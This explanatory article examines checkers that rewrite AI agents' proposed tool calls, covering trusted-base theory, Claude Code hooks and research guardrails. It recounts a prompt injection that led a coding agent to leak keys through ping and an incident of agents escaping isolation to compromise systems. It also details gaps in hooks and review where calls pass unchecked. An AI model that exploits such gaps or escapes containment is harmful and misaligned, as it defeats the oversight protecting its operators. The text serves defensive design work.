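# Checkers that rewrite an AI agent's actions, and the authority this gives them

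## What does a checker do to an agent's proposed action?

An AI agent is a language model that acts on the world by calling tools, which are programs that read files, run shell commands, send email or move money. The model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a tool call, which is structured text containing the tool's name and a value for each of its arguments. The call is only a proposal until the software around the model, called the harness, reads it and runs the tool.

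A checker is any component, whether a language model or an ordinary program, that handles an agent's proposed action before it runs. The simplest checkers either allow the action unchanged or block it. Others rewrite it, for example by cutting a line from an email, lowering an amount, adding an argument the agent left out of a call, or substituting a different call. The action that runs is then partly or wholly the checker's work. This matters for security because engineers have long separated the parts of a system that its safety depends on from the rest, and they try to keep the first group small.

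### Why agents need checking

*AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system that intercepts an agent's tool calls. The paper assumes that the agent is not designed to be hostile, but lists five ways it can still propose a harmful action. The agent may plan too eagerly, invent a file path or command, misread an ambiguous instruction, encounter a prompt injection in a tool's output, or work from a context that an outside user designed to mislead it.

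A language model takes in its instructions and its data as a single stream of text, so a sentence planted in a web page or document can work as an instruction. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, describes a case with the coding agent Claude Code. Hidden instructions in a code file led the agent to read secret keys from a configuration file and then run the network command `ping` so that the address lookup carried the keys to the attacker's server. Claude Code's check asked a person to approve many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but `ping` was on the list of commands that needed no approval.

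An agent can also do damage without an attacker. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that a cooperative agent can go beyond its assignment because its credentials allow it to, or carry a sensitive value from one tool into another. The position paper cites the incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, got round their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. It concludes that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security outside it. This conclusion rests partly on what the paper calls a conjecture, supported by the record so far, that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to tell instructions from data.

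### Where the check sits

*LEANGUARD* (2026), a guardrail verified with the proof language Lean, shows the usual arrangement. The model receives ordinary tool descriptions and makes an ordinary tool call. The host software intercepts the call before it reaches the tool and treats it as untrusted data. It then takes a snapshot of the real records, validates the arguments and determines for itself the facts needed to apply the rules, so an agent's mere claim that the customer has already approved has no effect.

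Approval and execution are different events, even where one process handles both. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) separate five stages in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a company preprint that has not been peer reviewed: someone proposes a request, someone authorises it, a component issues a command, the command reaches a boundary where it can still be refused, and the change in the world happens or does not. A checker can operate at any point between the first stage and the last.

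The idea of a checkpoint that no program can bypass is much older than language models. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) considered computers shared by people with different security clearances and assumed that some users would be malicious. The study proposed a *reference monitor*, which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required any mechanism that implements a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every such attempt, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

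Anderson qualified the second requirement. If the check is off for some programs, they count as part of the security apparatus and must also meet the other two requirements. His example was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell machine. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system, which handled input and output for the user, ran mostly with that check suspended. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it had to be small enough to verify, but with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

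*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which recur throughout the work on agents. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. *Least privilege* means that every program and user works with the smallest set of privileges the job requires.

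Complete mediation is hard to achieve for agents because they have so many ways to act. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, count 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect. A gateway in front of the tool servers sees the requests that pass through it and misses, for example, a network connection that the agent's own code opens directly. By their analysis five of the 15 paths escape every design short of one inside the operating system's kernel. Among the five are background processes that outlive the call that started them, and jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler. (Their test workload exercised only four of the paths, so much of the map rests on reasoning about the designs.)

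*AgentBouncer* (2026) checks below the level of the tool call, by intercepting system calls, the requests that a running tool makes to the kernel. A fixed profile decides the common requests, and a language model judges whether the rest are necessary and safe. A denied request never takes effect, but the tool can continue its harmless work. AgentBouncer occupies the position of a reference monitor, though no one can yet analyse a language model as completely as Anderson's third requirement demands. It also stores the model's decisions and reuses them when a request recurs during the run. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about reusing saved decisions in this way, because authority may have changed since the first decision.

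Least privilege is difficult to apply to an agent because its ideas for actions can come from sources other than the user. *AIRGuard* (2026) allows documents, packages and tool outputs to inform an agent's actions, but only the user or a protected policy can authorise those actions. As in older systems, a coarse policy also blocks legitimate work.

### The trusted base

In many real systems, protection is spread through large parts of the operating system and sometimes the application too. When the US Defense Department began grading computer systems in the 1980s, it therefore used a broader term than "monitor", *trusted computing base*, or trusted base for short. The trusted base contains every component whose failure can break a stated security property. A component is outside it if the property holds no matter what that component does. "Trusted" here means that the property depends on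 the component, which may still be unreliable. Engineers want to avoid that situation, but it becomes harder to rule out as the amount of code in the base grows.

The words "a stated security property" carry a lot of weight, and an example shows why. An agent handles the bills of a small company. It can call `pay_invoice(payee, amount, memo)` and has no other way to move money. Northgate, a printing firm, has sent a bill for 900 dollars, and the agent proposes to pay it:

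`pay_invoice("Northgate", 900, "Invoice 4471, customer tel. 555-0142")`

The company's policy, its written rules about which actions the agent may take, allows payments to 200 listed payees, including Northgate, in whole-dollar amounts from 1 to 500. This permits 100,000 combinations of payee and amount, with any memo. The policy does not allow a payment of 900 dollars to Northgate.

Whether a component belongs to the trusted base depends on the property being guaranteed. Suppose a small program reads the payee's name off the scanned bill. If the property is that no single payment exceeds 500 dollars, the program is not part of the trusted base, because the cap holds even if the program misreads every bill. If the property is that money goes only to the firm that sent the bill, the program is part of it. If the property is that no customer's telephone number leaves the company, the program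 is probably irrelevant, but whatever filters the memo is critical. Wu and colleagues similarly define the power to cause an action only relative to a particular action, a threat model and a set of assumptions.

Published designs for agents differ in which components they list as trusted to enforce the policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor. If the property being enforced concerns where data may flow, it adds the labels on the data and the machinery that carries them. It leaves tools out unless enforcement depends on some part of them. *AGATE* (2026), a defence that tracks where the material behind an action came from, has a longer list that includes the harness code that intercepts calls, the channel that delivers genuine approvals, and the access controls on the policy itself. AGATE also warns that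 enforcement still depends on the rest of the harness, even though the list omits it. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, adds scanners and trusted data transformations, which "must do what they claim".

All three exclude the agent's model from the components they trust. *AgentTrust* is less strict, calling the agent partially trusted and running its interceptor in the same process as the agent's runtime. It treats attackers who already control that runtime as out of scope.

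### Ten things a checker might do with the invoice

The table lists ten things a checker might do with the 900-dollar proposal, what runs as a result, and who wrote it. Two of them require a slightly different proposal, which the table describes.

| The checker's output | What runs | Who wrote the call that runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | The payment of 900 dollars | The agent |
| Refuse | Nothing | No one |
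| Ask a person | The payment of 900 dollars if the person approves, otherwise nothing | The agent |
| Refuse with feedback ("the limit is 500") | Nothing yet; perhaps later a new proposal for 500 dollars | The agent, after reading the checker's text |
| Redact the memo | The payment of 900 dollars, without the telephone number | The agent, except for the memo |
| Lower the amount | A payment of 500 dollars | The agent, except for the amount |
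| Fill in a missing payee (the agent left it blank) | A payment of 900 dollars to the payee that the checker supplied | The agent, except for the payee |
| Split the payment | Two payments, of 500 and 400 dollars | The checker, from the agent's material |
| Replace the call | A different call, say `hold_invoice(4471)` | The checker |
| Choose among several proposals (the agent sent three) | The one that the checker picked | The agent |

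A checker that can only allow or refuse a proposed action is a *veto-only* checker. One that can cause a different action to run is an *editor*, whether it changes one word of the memo or the entire call. It counts as an editor however rarely it uses this ability, even if it has allowed its last thousand proposals unchanged.

Some of these outputs still violate the policy. Allowing the call is a mistake by the checker. Redacting the memo removes the telephone number but leaves the amount at 900 dollars, and filling in the payee doesn't change the amount either. Lowering the amount and splitting the payment both produce calls that the policy allows, but the company may not have wanted either of them. It may have wanted the bill paid in full, or it may have set the limit so that a manager would look at any bill of this size. The *intent* is what the user wanted done, including whatever the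 policy leaves unstated, and a system can enforce a policy perfectly without serving the intent. The position paper treats the gap between policy and intent as an open research problem.

Asking a person to approve an action keeps the agent's wording, but the approval can be applied to the wrong call. *LEANGUARD* ties each confirmation to the exact proposal and the state of the records at that moment, and lets the host use it only once. Without these limits, approval of Northgate's 900-dollar payment could be used for a different payment, or for the same one twice. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* requires the person's answer to travel over a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge. Neither measure helps when a person approves a prompt without understanding it.

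Two of the outputs fall between vetoing and editing. *Feedback* is text that the checker returns to the agent after a refusal, and the agent may use it to write a new proposal. The checker examines that proposal like any other, but the figure of 500 dollars in it came from the checker. When the checker chooses among several proposals, it writes no text, but it determines which of the agent's proposed payments goes out.

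The other edits are clearer cases. When the checker lowers the amount, fills in the payee, splits the payment or replaces the call, the payment software acts on values that the agent never proposed. Anderson's reference monitor validated references but did not write them, so he had no reason to ask who had written the action. An editing checker does raise that question, because a component that can write an executable call seems to have some power over what happens to the money. It also raises the question of whether writing that call puts the checker inside the trusted base.

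## Where do agent systems let a checker change the action, and what do they gain?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users install code that can edit its actions. This code, called a hook, runs when a particular event occurs in a session, such as a tool request from the model. Anthropic's developer guide *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* suggests using hooks to block dangerous commands, but also to clean up data, insert credentials and redirect file paths. Some research systems go further and replace the whole action, in one case with a plan that a second language model writes at that moment, while others only give advice.

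### Rewriting arguments in Claude Code

The hook that can edit an action, `PreToolUse`, runs after the model writes a tool call and before Claude Code acts on it. Claude Code passes the hook the tool's name and arguments. The hook can return a decision about the call, and can also return a new set of arguments in a field called `updatedInput`. If the call goes ahead, the tool normally runs with the new arguments.

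The field changes the arguments but not the choice of tool. This is hardly a limit for the shell tool, because its main argument is the command to run.

In Anthropic's worked example, a hook intercepts every call to the `Write` tool and adds `/sandbox` to the start of the file path. An agent that tries to write to `/etc/hosts` writes to `/sandbox/etc/hosts` instead, with the contents unchanged.

Who examines the changed call depends on the decision that the hook returns with it:

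- With `allow`, Claude Code approves the changed call without asking the user.
- With `ask`, the user sees the changed call and decides.
- With no decision, the changed call goes through the normal permission checks.
- With `defer`, which pauses the run so that an outside program can answer later, Claude Code ignores the change.

So the permission checks apply to the edited call if the hook returns no decision. According to Anthropic, a denial from any hook or permission rule overrides an `allow`, but its guide does not specify whether Claude Code checks deny rules against the original arguments or the rewritten ones. A company that relies on deny rules would have to test this before adding a hook that edits calls.

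Suppose the company with the Northgate bill ran its agent this way, with a hook that removes telephone numbers from memos. If the hook returns the cleaned memo with `allow`, it also approves the payee and the 900 dollars, which its code never checked. Unless another rule applies, the user won't see a prompt where they might have noticed the amount. The hook can avoid this by returning the cleaned memo with no decision.

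In an earlier version of the guide, Anthropic told developers that they must return `allow` whenever they used `updatedInput`, so a hook that followed the guide could not correct one argument without approving the whole call.

The same earlier version ran hooks in the order the developer listed them. Its example put an authorisation check before a step that sanitised the arguments, so the check saw the unsanitised arguments. In the current version, all matching hooks run in parallel and finish in no fixed order, and Anthropic advises developers to write each one so that it doesn't depend on another running first. A developer therefore can't rely on a second `PreToolUse` hook to inspect what the first one wrote.

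Claude Code also rewrites some actions itself. For the tools that read and write files, it expands relative paths and `~` into absolute paths before any hook runs, so an agent can't get round a rule about a directory by writing the path differently.

### When the reviewer saw a different call

Claude Code has an *auto mode*, in which a classifier makes many of the permission decisions that would otherwise go to the user. An editing hook creates a problem in this mode because the review on Anthropic's server covers the arguments the model wrote, not the edited ones the tool is about to run with.

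Anthropic's reference documentation for hooks describes a way around this. If a hook rewrites a call in auto mode and returns no decision, Claude Code can deny the changed call. The model can then submit the changed call as its own proposal, which the server reviews. If the model repeats the changed arguments exactly in its next response, the hook runs again. The hook can still refuse the call or send it to the user, but Claude Code discards any further rewriting, so if the call runs, it runs as the server reviewed it.

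This turns the edit into a suggestion that takes effect only if the agent adopts it, and it stops the hook from editing after the review. It also requires an extra round with the model. There is a large exception for shell commands and file edits, the calls with which a coding agent can do the most damage. In interactive terminal sessions and VS Code sessions connected directly to Anthropic's API, a command hook from a settings file or a plugin can usually change them without the denial.

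A few other calls have special rules, including calls to `Monitor`, a second tool through which the model can start shell commands. A hook registered only for `Bash`, the ordinary shell tool, also runs on `Monitor` commands. It can refuse them or have Claude Code ask the user, but its approvals and rewrites, which work on `Bash` commands, have no effect on them.

The tool `AskUserQuestion` asks the user multiple-choice questions. A hook can supply the answers by returning them in `updatedInput` with `allow`, and the tool then runs without a prompt. Anthropic provides this so companies can collect answers through their own interfaces, but the returned fields don't prove that a person gave the answers. Anthropic does not let a hook skip the approval prompt for external tools that their providers mark as requiring user interaction, because Claude Code cannot confirm that the interaction took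 place.

### When the edit fails or goes unnoticed

By default, most failures of a hook script do not stop the call. If the script is missing, crashes or prints malformed output, Claude Code reports an error and continues the call. If the company's memo hook crashed, the memo would therefore go out with the telephone number in it, unless another check caught it. Developers can change this for hooks that run as commands or web requests by setting `onFailure` to `block`. Hooks written as callbacks in Anthropic's software development kit already block the call if they time out.

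The agent may find out about an edit only afterwards. In the sandbox example, the `Write` tool's result includes the path actually used, so the model can notice the change if it reads the result carefully. Another kind of hook, `PostToolUse`, can replace a tool's output before the model sees it, which could remove that path from the result.

With `ask`, the user sees a prompt with the changed call and a label showing whether the hook came from a settings file, a plugin or a skill (a package of instructions that the agent can load). With `allow`, the user sees no such prompt. The hook can send the user a message, but only if its developer includes one.

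### Substitutes written in advance

A hook's author can write any code. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) instead proposes a small language for rules. Each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to test, and what to do if they hold. In the introductory example, a user asks an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob. The user's son is called Bob, but a new colleague might have the same name. The rule runs before any transfer and, if the recipient is not a verified family member, asks the user to confirm the transfer.

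AgentSpec has four general responses. `stop` ends the action, and `user_inspection` asks the user. `llm_self_examine` has a language model reconsider the situation and decide what to do next. `invoke_action` runs a predefined action. Only this last response makes AgentSpec an editor, because the substitute comes from the rule rather than the agent.

The paper's formal statement of the goal covers both refusals and substitutions. Let $\tau_i$ be the sequence of states and actions so far and $a_i$ the action the agent plans next. The system checks the pair against the rules, and if it finds a potential violation, it intervenes so that the sequence continues with some other action $a'_i$ and remains safe. Safety is the only condition on $a'_i$, so paying Bob nothing and paying him one dollar would both satisfy it.

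Wang and colleagues apply the language to agents that run code, simulated household robots, and self-driving cars. Rules for the cars can respond to events such as a red light or a pedestrian, and can test whether an obstacle is within a given distance. The cars are also the clearest case for replacing an action instead of only blocking it. If a checker blocks a bank transfer, no money moves, but a car at speed keeps moving after a checker rejects its next manoeuvre, so something has to choose another one.

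The rules reportedly prevented unsafe executions in over 90 per cent of the code-agent cases, eliminated the hazardous actions in the household tasks, and prevented every law violation in the driving scenarios tested, with a delay measured in milliseconds. These figures measure only harm prevented, so a rule that halts the agent would score the same as one that gives it a useful alternative.

A language model can also write the rules. The rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for household robots had a precision of 95.56 per cent and a recall of 70.96 per cent, so nearly everything they flagged was risky, but they missed about three risks in ten. Its driving rules prevented law-breaking in five of eight scenarios. A model that writes a rule containing `invoke_action` is in effect choosing the substitute action ahead of time. This is still safer than choosing it during the run, because the user can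 review the rule before it takes effect.

### A model that rewrites the plan

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that gives language models much more freedom. It examines an agent's planned sequence of actions. One model analyses the risks and decides whether to write a small Python program to detect them. If it writes one, a second model looks for a similar program in a library and merges the two. EVOLVE then tries out both the program and the agent's actions in a sandbox, which may be a real container or a language model's simulation of one. An auditing model reviews the evidence and labels the interaction safe or unsafe.

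In the basic version, an unsafe verdict means refusal. An optional component, the RevisionAgent, instead replans the actions, aiming to remove the danger while keeping what the user wanted. Its prompt contains the user's request, the agent's actions, the risk analysis and one example, in which a plan to heat an electronic device in a microwave becomes a plan to put the device on a table. The model returns a new sequence of actions as a single string, and the output format has no field for explaining the change.

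The prompt includes no list of permitted actions and no written policy. The paper also describes no second verdict on the revised plan, although the original plan had to go through the sandbox and the auditor. This is odd, because when a detection program fails its audit, a model repairs it and the auditor examines it again, for up to three rounds. The system discards any program that still fails.

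Their own measurements show that a model told to write secure code often fails, and that checking and repairing the code helps a lot. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o, more than 20 per cent of newly generated programs contained security weaknesses on average, even though the prompt told the model to avoid them. For programming tasks with DeepSeek, auditing and repair reduced the share with weaknesses from 44.78 to 8.20 per cent. A language model judged which programs had weaknesses, and human reviewers who examined samples agreed with it more than 90 per cent of the time. These figures cover only code, so they are not direct evidence about revised plans.

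The evidence for the revisions themselves is a handful of illustrated cases. In a household simulator, the system put a phone on a table instead of in a microwave, dropped a basketball instead of throwing it at a mirror, and replanned how to handle a computer to avoid damaging it. The first case is almost the same as the example in the prompt, so it is weak evidence of how the component handles unfamiliar problems. It's also debatable whether these revisions preserve the user's intent, though Yang and colleagues say the phone revision does. Someone who wanted the phone in the microwave did not get that, and a refusal would have prevented the fire just as well.

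A test with a real robotic arm is more persuasive. The arm had to move a knife along a path blocked by a cube. The revised plan moved the cube out of the way first, so the user got what they asked for, whereas a refusal would have left the job undone. In the same set of tests, the system blocked two other tasks, swinging a knife and dropping a cube on a person. It also refused to let a software agent transfer five dollars to an unverified address. Perhaps some actions have no safe version worth running.

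### Systems that stop at advice

Other designers do not let the checker write the action. *Progent* (2025) uses rules that allow or forbid a tool call based on its arguments. Each rule also specifies a fallback for when it blocks a call: end the run, let the user decide, or return an error message in place of the tool's result. None of these runs a substitute action, though the paper allows for other kinds of fallback. The default is the error message, which tells the agent why the call was blocked. In the paper's running example, a rule blocks an email at the fourth step, and the agent reads the error message and completes the legitimate task at the fifth.

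When *AgentTrust* decides to block an action, warn about it or ask for a review, its SafeFix component checks the action against 37 fixed rules. Each rule has a text pattern and a function that produces a safer alternative. For the command `chmod 777`, which lets everyone on the machine change a file, SafeFix proposes `chmod 755`, which lets only the owner change it. For a web request over `http`, it proposes the encrypted `https`.

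SafeFix only adds these proposals to its report and does not change the verdict. A blocked command remains blocked until someone submits a new one. A warning does not prevent execution, so the original command can still run even though the report proposes a safer one.

There is good reason not to apply the proposals automatically. One rule covers commands that download a script and run it immediately. Its alternative downloads the script, prints it on the screen and then runs it. A person entering those steps one at a time could read the script and stop, but as a single command the alternative runs the script anyway. Another proposal, for an agent about to add a file of secrets to a code repository, is to put that file on the repository's ignore list. That is sensible advice, but it isn't a command that a machine could run in place of the original.

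### The case for repairing an action

These systems suggest several reasons to edit an action when a refusal would be simpler.

The most obvious gain is that the agent can carry on with its task, as when the robotic arm delivers the knife or the coding agent's writes go to a sandbox. After a plain refusal, the agent has to work out what was wrong and try again, and it may give up. An edit by fixed code also avoids another call to the model.

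An editor can also supply something the agent doesn't have. If a hook inserts a password just before the tool runs, the model never has to see it, so an attacker using prompt injection has less to steal. A checker that only refused the call and explained the problem couldn't achieve this, because the agent would need to know the password to write a better call.

Sometimes, as with the moving car, there is no harmless way to do nothing.

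The last reason to let a checker edit actions is that its false alarms might do less harm. *AgentTrust* tested its fixed rules on 300 actions, of which its author had labelled 133 as safe and 129 as ones to block. The rules let through 5.4 per cent of the actions they should have blocked and flagged 2.3 per cent of the safe ones. With the language model DeepSeek-V3 added as a second opinion, the checker let through 0.8 per cent of the actions it should have blocked but flagged 9.0 per cent of the safe ones. It caught about six more dangerous actions and flagged about nine more safe ones. If a checker could respond to a doubtful action with a mild edit, such as moving a file write into a sandbox, its mistakes might do less harm, and its owner could make it more cautious. This is a hypothesis, since the test did not include such edits.

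The results from these systems don't show how large this benefit is, because they don't separate the effect of the edit from the effect of stopping the original action.

Yang and colleagues report the most extensive results. They tested EVOLVE with four models on 571 records from one benchmark, 817 from a second and 352 tasks from a third. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.86 and 0.92, and it came first in all 12 combinations of benchmark and model. But the task was to classify each interaction as safe or unsafe, so a system that refused every unsafe plan would get the same score as one that revised each of them well. The 93.3 per cent accuracy they report for 45 scenarios in the household simulator also measures detection.

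*AgentTrust* reports a test with SafeFix switched off. Accuracy was the same with or without it, at 95.0 per cent on the 300 actions and 95.4 per cent on a second set of 630. This confirms that SafeFix's suggestions don't affect the verdict. The test recorded only verdicts, so it can't show whether the suggestions helped anyone finish a task.

A proper comparison would give the same proposals to the same checker under three conditions: plain refusal, refusal with an explanation, and editing. Without the explanation condition, an experiment could credit editing with a gain that came from telling the agent what was wrong. In the blocked email example from *Progent*, an explanation was enough for the agent to finish the job.

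The experiment would also have to measure whether the user got what they wanted, since a simple test might count a 500-dollar payment on Northgate's 900-dollar bill as a completed task.

The table below separates the systems that can put their own action into effect from those that cannot.

| System | What it may change | Who or what writes the change | Is the result checked again? | Who finds out? |
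| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code hooks (Anthropic) | The arguments of a tool call, including an entire shell command | The hook's code, which may itself call a model | By the normal permission checks if the hook returns no decision; by the user with `ask`; with `allow`, approval is automatic and the guide leaves the treatment of deny rules unclear | The user with `ask`; the agent if the tool's result reveals the change |
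| AgentSpec (Wang and colleagues) | The next action, through `invoke_action` | The author of the rule, who may be a person or a model | The stated goal is that the resulting sequence is safe | The user, if the rule asks for inspection |
| RevisionAgent (Yang and colleagues) | The whole sequence of actions | A language model, during the run | The described method has no second verdict | The output contains the new actions and no explanation |
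| SafeFix (*AgentTrust*) | Nothing; it suggests an alternative | 37 fixed rules | A new command would need a new verdict | Whoever reads the report |
| *Progent* | Nothing; it returns an error message by default | Fixed rules | A new call has to satisfy the rules | The agent, through the message; the user, if the rule says so |

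## Why does emitting an action give a checker authority?

An editor with no bank password and no tools of its own can still move the company's money if the harness runs whatever call the editor returns. The editor then has *authority*, the power to bring about an outcome in the system, even if no one meant to grant it. The argument for treating such a checker as part of the security core has five steps.

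1. The agent makes a proposal, $p$. The checker reads it along with other material, $x$, which might include the policy, the conversation so far or a scanned bill. The checker returns $C(p, x)$, and the harness runs that. If the checker returns nothing, written $\varnothing$, the harness runs nothing.
2. Some calls are bad, in the sense that running them breaks a stated security property. Let $B$ be the set of bad calls.
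3. A veto-only checker can return only $p$ or $\varnothing$. If a bad call runs, that call must have been $p$. The agent proposed it and the checker let it through, so both went wrong.
4. An unrestricted editor can return any call that the tools accept. It can return a member of $B$ even when $p$ is harmless, and then only the editor has gone wrong.
5. If one component can break a property without help, the property depends on that component. The unrestricted editor therefore belongs to the trusted base.

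Take the company's payment policy as the property, with its 200 listed payees and its limit of 500 dollars. Under a veto-only checker, the 900-dollar payment to Northgate goes out only if the agent proposes it and the checker wrongly approves it. Now suppose that Northgate's next bill is for 300 dollars and the agent proposes to pay exactly that. Even if an attacker controls the checker completely, either Northgate gets its 300 dollars or nobody gets anything. (An unpaid bill can do harm too, but it isn't a forbidden payment.)

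With an editor in the same place, the agent again proposes 300 dollars to Northgate, and this could run instead:

`pay_invoice("Halden Trading", 9000, "Invoice 4502")`

Halden Trading is not on the list, the amount is 18 times the limit, and the agent did nothing wrong. The cause might be a bug in the editor or something in $x$. If the editor is a language model that reads the scanned bill, a prompt injection in the bill's small print can affect it even though the agent ignored that text.

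Suppose an agent proposes a forbidden payment once in 100 calls, and a veto-only checker wrongly approves one forbidden payment in 100. If the errors are independent, one call in 10,000 ends in a forbidden payment. Suppose an editor misses forbidden proposals at the same rate but also turns one harmless proposal in 100 into a forbidden payment. The total rises to one call in 100. Assuming independence favors the veto-only design, because one poisoned bill could mislead both models.

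Step 5 needs a qualification. Designers often assume that an attacker may control the agent. In that case, a veto-only checker is also in the trusted base if it is the only checker, because a hijacked agent can pay anyone if the checker approves everything. This is why Anderson's reference monitor had to be trustworthy, even though it never wrote an action.

Suppose a short program enforces the policy by testing every payment against the list and the limit, and the company adds a language model as a second checker. If the model can only refuse calls, the guarantee holds whatever the model does, so the model stays outside the trusted base. If the model can rewrite calls after the program has tested them, the guarantee holds only if the rewritten calls also comply with the policy.

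### Authority without permission

The company's access records might not reveal the editor's power. They would show that the payment program has the bank credential and that the harness may call the payment program, but they might not mention the editor at all.

This case fits a distinction that computer scientists draw between a program's *permissions* and its *authority*. Its permissions are the accesses the system's rules grant it directly. Its authority also includes what it can bring about indirectly, through other programs that act on what it sends them. Miller (2006) defined both terms informally in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis on access control. Miller and Shapiro had already objected in *Paradigm Regained* that existing analysis looked only at the arrangement of access rights. In *Authority Analysis for Least Privilege Environments*, Murray and Lowe treat a subject's authority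 as all the effects it can cause, and find those effects by analysing causation in a formal model of the system. In *Permission and Authority Revisited*, Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) proposed formal definitions for a small programming language, with separate bounds on, for example, current and eventual authority.

By any of these accounts, the editor has no permission to pay and the authority to make every payment that the harness can make.

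Miller also defines two terms that can describe who depends on the editor. A program *relies upon* a component if the program's correct behaviour is allowed to depend on the component's. If every program in a group relies upon the same component, that component is a *central point of failure* for the group. Miller's example is the platform under a set of programs, including the operating system's kernel and the people who administer it.

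An editor that sits in front of every tool is in a similar position. Even if the payment, mail and file programs have no bugs, a faulty editor can make each of them do the wrong thing. Miller's main advice for a platform is to make it smaller and cleaner, which lowers the chance of a flaw but leaves everything above it exposed if a flaw exists. That advice is hard to follow when the editor is a large language model.

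### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

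Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which authority to use for a particular write.

An editor has the same difficulty. It draws on the agent's proposal and on $x$, parts of which strangers may have written, and the harness runs the result with the company's credential. The call names a payee, but nothing in it shows whether the name came from the agent, the policy or the small print on a bill.

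Hardy's story also shows how a program can become unsafe without any change to its code. The compiler's output routine was correct until the staff added the licence.

SafeFix, a component of *AgentTrust*, only suggests safer commands. If an engineer later connected its suggestions directly to the shell, SafeFix would become an editor, and every weak suggestion would run as a command. Someone reviewing only SafeFix's code would miss this, because that code would not have changed.

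Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. With capabilities, the compiler would write its debugging output through a reference the user supplied, and a user with no right to the billing file could not supply a reference to it.

### Authors and approvers

Businesses divided this kind of power among their staff long before they had computers. In 1987 Clark and Wilson compared commercial with military security and argued that most companies care more about the integrity of their records than about secrecy. *Commercial Security*, a teaching text hosted by the University of Cambridge, explains that a company can count its stock or money and compare the result with the computer's records. It also describes separation of function, or separation of duty, which stops one person from carrying out a sensitive function alone.

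Clark and Wilson's model distinguishes procedures that verify data from procedures that transform it. When a verification procedure fails, an existing error goes unnoticed, but when a transformation procedure fails, it can introduce an error into correct records. The model requires both to be certified, but to different standards. A verifier must recognise valid data, while a transformer must produce valid data whenever it starts with valid data. A checker that can only veto actions does just the verifier's job, while one that can also rewrite them does both.

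Separation of duty can apply to each item separately. A clerk may prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques for others, but may not do both for the same voucher. An editor that returns a call unchanged has only approved it, but if it changes the payee and approves the result, it has both prepared and approved the same call. On this view, the company needs a second approver only for the calls that the editor changed.

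*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to agents. L3M is a runtime, developed at Amazon in the programming language Lean, in which no party may both author an effect and authorise it. An agent can edit a Makefile, a file of build commands, but only a person can approve the file for use. The approval covers the exact bytes the person read, so any later edit cancels it.

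L3M's default review covers calls that the system can neither undo nor confine in advance. A reviewing model without tools reads the proposed call and the agent's reason for it, then labels the call safe or "wild". It may also suggest a safer alternative. For example, if an agent asks to search a folder with a shell command, the reviewer may suggest a built-in search tool that does the same thing.

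The reviewer cannot put its suggestion into effect. Its verdict goes back to the agent, which can keep the call, switch to another or withdraw it. If the agent insists on a call that the reviewer labelled wild, the two exchange arguments for one more round by default, and if they still disagree a person decides. L3M ignores any tool calls in the reviewer's reply. Eisenach and colleagues prove that a reviewed call runs only after a safe verdict that the agent kept or a disagreement that the person resolved in the call's favour. (For unattended sessions, the person gives the answer in advance, and the default is no.)

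This proof covers the procedure, not the reviewer's judgment. For instance, if the agent's stated reason omits where a value came from, the reviewer might approve a call it should have stopped. Eisenach and colleagues therefore call review an extra layer of defence. They do not include the reviewing model among the components they trust, and they rely on other code to limit which files, hosts and tools the agent can reach.

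### Counting who has to act together

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures authority by identifying which participants, whether people or language models, can together bring about a particular outcome. An access list, by contrast, shows who has permission. A *minimal sufficient coalition* is a group that can bring about the outcome, but cannot if any member leaves.

They illustrate the idea with three versions of a bank that owes a client compensation. In the first, the case handler has no access to payments, so no coalition can pay. In the second, the case handler can pay directly and is the only minimal coalition. In the third, a payment reviewer has to approve the request, so the only minimal coalition consists of the case handler and the reviewer.

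From these coalitions they derive three measures over a fixed list of $n$ outcomes:

- *System Authority* is the fraction of the outcomes that the system can bring about at all.
- *Authority Separation* is the average size of the smallest sufficient coalition, taken over the achievable outcomes.
- *Principal Authority* measures how much one participant can do. For each outcome $o$, let $d(P, o)$ be the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes participant $P$, or infinity if there is none. The participant's score is

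$$a(P) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{o}\frac{1}{d(P,o)}.$$

A participant who can bring about an outcome alone scores 1 for it. If two participants must act together, each scores 1/2, and a participant who can't contribute scores 0. The scores don't have to add up to 1. If two agents can each delete a file alone, both score 1. Chen and colleagues call this *authority replication*, and they call it *authority separation* when two participants must act together.

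The researchers applied the measures to 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the workspace. They inspected the source code of specific versions and carried out the operations in controlled environments with synthetic data. They made the approval decisions themselves, so the results show what approval makes possible, not how often a reviewer would give it.

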